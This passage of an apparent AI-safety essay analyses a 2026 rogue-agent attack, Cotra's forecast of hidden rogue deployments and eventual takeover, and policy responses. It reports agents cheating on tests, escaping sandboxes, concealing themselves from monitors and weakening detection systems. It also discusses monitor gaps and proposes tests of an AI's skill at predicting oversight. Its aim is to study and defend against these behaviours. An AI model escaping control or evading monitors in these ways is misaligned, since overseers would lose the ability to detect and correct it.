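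Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that harm grows in step with capability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet, so people might see only small incidents before a catastrophe. They accept that a minor disaster could lead to drastic action if politicians already wanted it. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq after the 11 September attacks. Iraq was largely unconnected with the attacks, but people in the US government had already favoured an invasion.

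*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post from August 2026, lists the conditions an incident must meet to produce an effective response. The incident has to come in time and make a sudden, strong and unexpected impression. People have to blame AI for it and want to restrain AI development as a result, and somebody needs to have a suitable policy ready. The post examines AI-assisted pandemics, military uses and attacks on infrastructure, and concludes that quite plausibly no warning shot will lead to an adequate response. It leaves rogue AI systems for later work.

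The July attack meets some of these conditions unusually well. OpenAI said that AI was responsible, which left no doubt about the cause. The attack also surprised even experts. Cotra began her investigation thinking that a few agents had broken out separately to get the answers to their test.

But the attack made a weak impression on everyone else, probably because it hurt so few people. 80,000 Hours notes that it did no major damage to Hugging Face's systems or customers. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited Congress that summer, reporters in the corridors asked him little about it, according to the newsletter issue *AI #179 Part 2*. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* says its writer had always expected society to crack down on AI companies once the danger became real. After the attack, the writer found that society was mostly not waking up to the danger, but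 still hoped the attack might change that.

### Cotra's forecast

In late August 2026, Cotra wrote that the attack felt to her more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She was comparing how many agents took part, how well they cooperated, and how ambitious and deceptive they were. The change was very large by those measures, but small in the amount of harm done.

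She expects agents to be capable of a hidden, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company within six months, by the end of February 2027. She does not predict a takeover by then, but says one could follow later as the agents brought newer models into the group, weakened the systems meant to detect them, and took over more of the company's work. By the time governments and armies depended on those systems, the agents might be able to seize power by force.

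Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a similar timescale for a different danger, one that would be easy to notice. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, he wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

Cotra's forecast is harder to check, since a successful hidden deployment would look the same as no deployment. She isn't sure that people will get another warning as clear as July's, because later groups of agents could cover their tracks better and companies could play down what they find. The noisy incidents of October and November show that some agents are still easy to catch. They are weaker evidence that all agents are easy to catch, because people only hear about the ones that somebody caught.

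Her forecast might come true even if agents became no better at predicting investigators, because a company that wasn't looking could miss a badly hidden deployment for months.

### What companies and governments did after July

OpenAI had the most to explain and reacted first. In August it paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would need about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, according to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. OpenAI is short of chips, so its willingness to use that much computing power on monitoring is good evidence that it took the problem seriously.

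OpenAI paused training again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Training resumed 11 days later without access to the live internet. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* explains that the models now practise on stored copies of web pages. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. These warnings begin to address the problem Hugging Face had when it could not identify its attacker.

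Keeping models offline makes everyone safer, but it also makes an absence of public failures less informative, because an overconfident AI with no internet access has fewer chances to fail in public. If its chance of a quiet year rose from 0.2 to 0.8 in the earlier example, a quiet year would lower the probability of such an AI only from 30% to 26%. People might credit better behaviour for a quiet year that was due to the lack of internet access.

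Some of the response was coordinated. Nvidia led more than 100 organisations in forming an alliance to develop security standards for AI agents. Employees of AI companies backed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, a petition for the industry to control the speed of AI development. Altman called it "very important" and said OpenAI had helped with its wording, but he avoided the word "deceleration". Hindustan Times says that companies often call for a slowdown and never seem to follow through. OpenAI's pauses are partial exceptions, though they were short and no other company had to match them.

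Governments moved more towards cooperating with the companies than controlling them. On 29 September, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The administration issued an executive order the same day, and the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

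In October President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force. Its stated job is to coordinate federal work so that America keeps its lead in AI, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). An organisation with that purpose could still help in an emergency, but it might be reluctant to order a shutdown that would let other countries catch up. The committee in *AI 2027* faces the same conflict when it votes to keep using a dangerous model.

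The accord became more specific on 3 December, when the companies met the task force. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring model safety by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Those controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, so they address what happened in July quite directly. TNOnline's *EUA* (2026) adds that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

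In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further and introduced an outright ban on superintelligence. *AI 185 Preference Cascade* describes such a ban as less far-fetched than it had been, and gives much of the credit to a researcher who publicly resigned from Anthropic with a warning about AI. If that is right, the July attack may not have been enough to change many minds without a person's public warning.

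In November, after outages at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase, the homeland security secretary said on television that a contact in the technology industry suspected superintelligence. He also said he was 98% certain that the outages were not cyberattacks. It was a false alarm, and the causes that investigators reported were ordinary, including a router installation and a software bug. Officials now at least consider rogue AI as an explanation, but repeated false alarms could teach people to ignore a real one. An AI would benefit from that without having to foresee it.

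By December 2026, the warning had changed how companies guard their models, and work on shared standards had begun. It had not led to a tested plan for several companies and governments to act together against an AI that was spreading. An overconfident AI that expected people to do nothing would be wrong about the developers, though governments might indeed do nothing, at least until it openly tried to take power.

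### Measuring the skill before an incident

OpenAI's tests during its September pause came close to measuring this skill. The company told teams of agents to escape their restricted environments, reach the live internet and contact agents in other environments. The agents did all three, using previously unknown software flaws. But OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" and also hide from its monitors, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

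Separating escape from concealment is useful because an AI can be excellent at one and poor at the other. The result is still hard to interpret, since the agents might have failed to hide because they predicted the monitors badly or because the monitors were too good for prediction to help. "Trivially" also does not rule out routes that took some effort. And monitors can have gaps that an AI could use without any insight. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that an earlier review of OpenAI's systems had found a flaw that could have kept hundreds of agents' actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

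Researchers could learn more by asking an AI, before each attempt in a sealed test, how likely the monitors are to catch it. They could then compare its forecasts with what happened. A standard measure is the Brier score, the average of

(f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability of getting caught, and o is 1 if the monitors catch the attempt and 0 if they don't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the monitors catch 60 of 100 attempts.

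| Type of AI | Its forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 10% for every attempt | 0.49 |
| Aware of its ignorance | 60% for every attempt | 0.24 |
| Skilled | 90% for each attempt that the monitors catch, 10% for the others | 0.01 |

A model that tries to escape too early, one that waits, and one that chooses its moment well might escape equally often, so a test that only counted escapes wouldn't distinguish them. A model's forecasts would show which it was likely to do. A fall in the forecasting score from one model to the next would be a warning sign even without an incident. A hostile AI could give bad forecasts on purpose, so researchers would also need to check whether it chose the safer attempts more often than its forecasts implied.

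Human defenders should also change their methods partway through some tests without announcing it. A model that had only learned a fixed set of rules would carry on as before, while one that understood the defenders might notice the change or even expect it. None of the published tests of current models measures this, although it is the ability an AI would need most against a coordinated response.

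Companies could estimate how many real incidents their monitors miss by planting fake ones. Suppose monitors catch 80 of 100 planted attempts in one year and find 8 real ones. If real attempts are as easy to catch as planted ones, there were probably about 10 real attempts. If the monitors catch only 20 of 100 planted attempts the next year and find 4 real ones, there were probably about 20. A company that published only the incidents it found would appear to be getting safer, even though the number of real attempts had probably doubled.

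A test of planning depth could miss all of this. Most of METR's time horizon tasks have no opponent, so a model could get much better at judging investigators while its time horizon stayed the same. Similarly, Diplodocus outplayed DORA at Diplomacy without looking further ahead.

A longer horizon could cause the opposite mistake. If people took it as proof that a model could outwit them, they might prepare for a patient, skilled opponent and overlook a reckless one about to act foolishly with much greater abilities than before. Developers would need to track both measurements for each new model, and test its adversary modeling before giving it access to the systems that monitor it.
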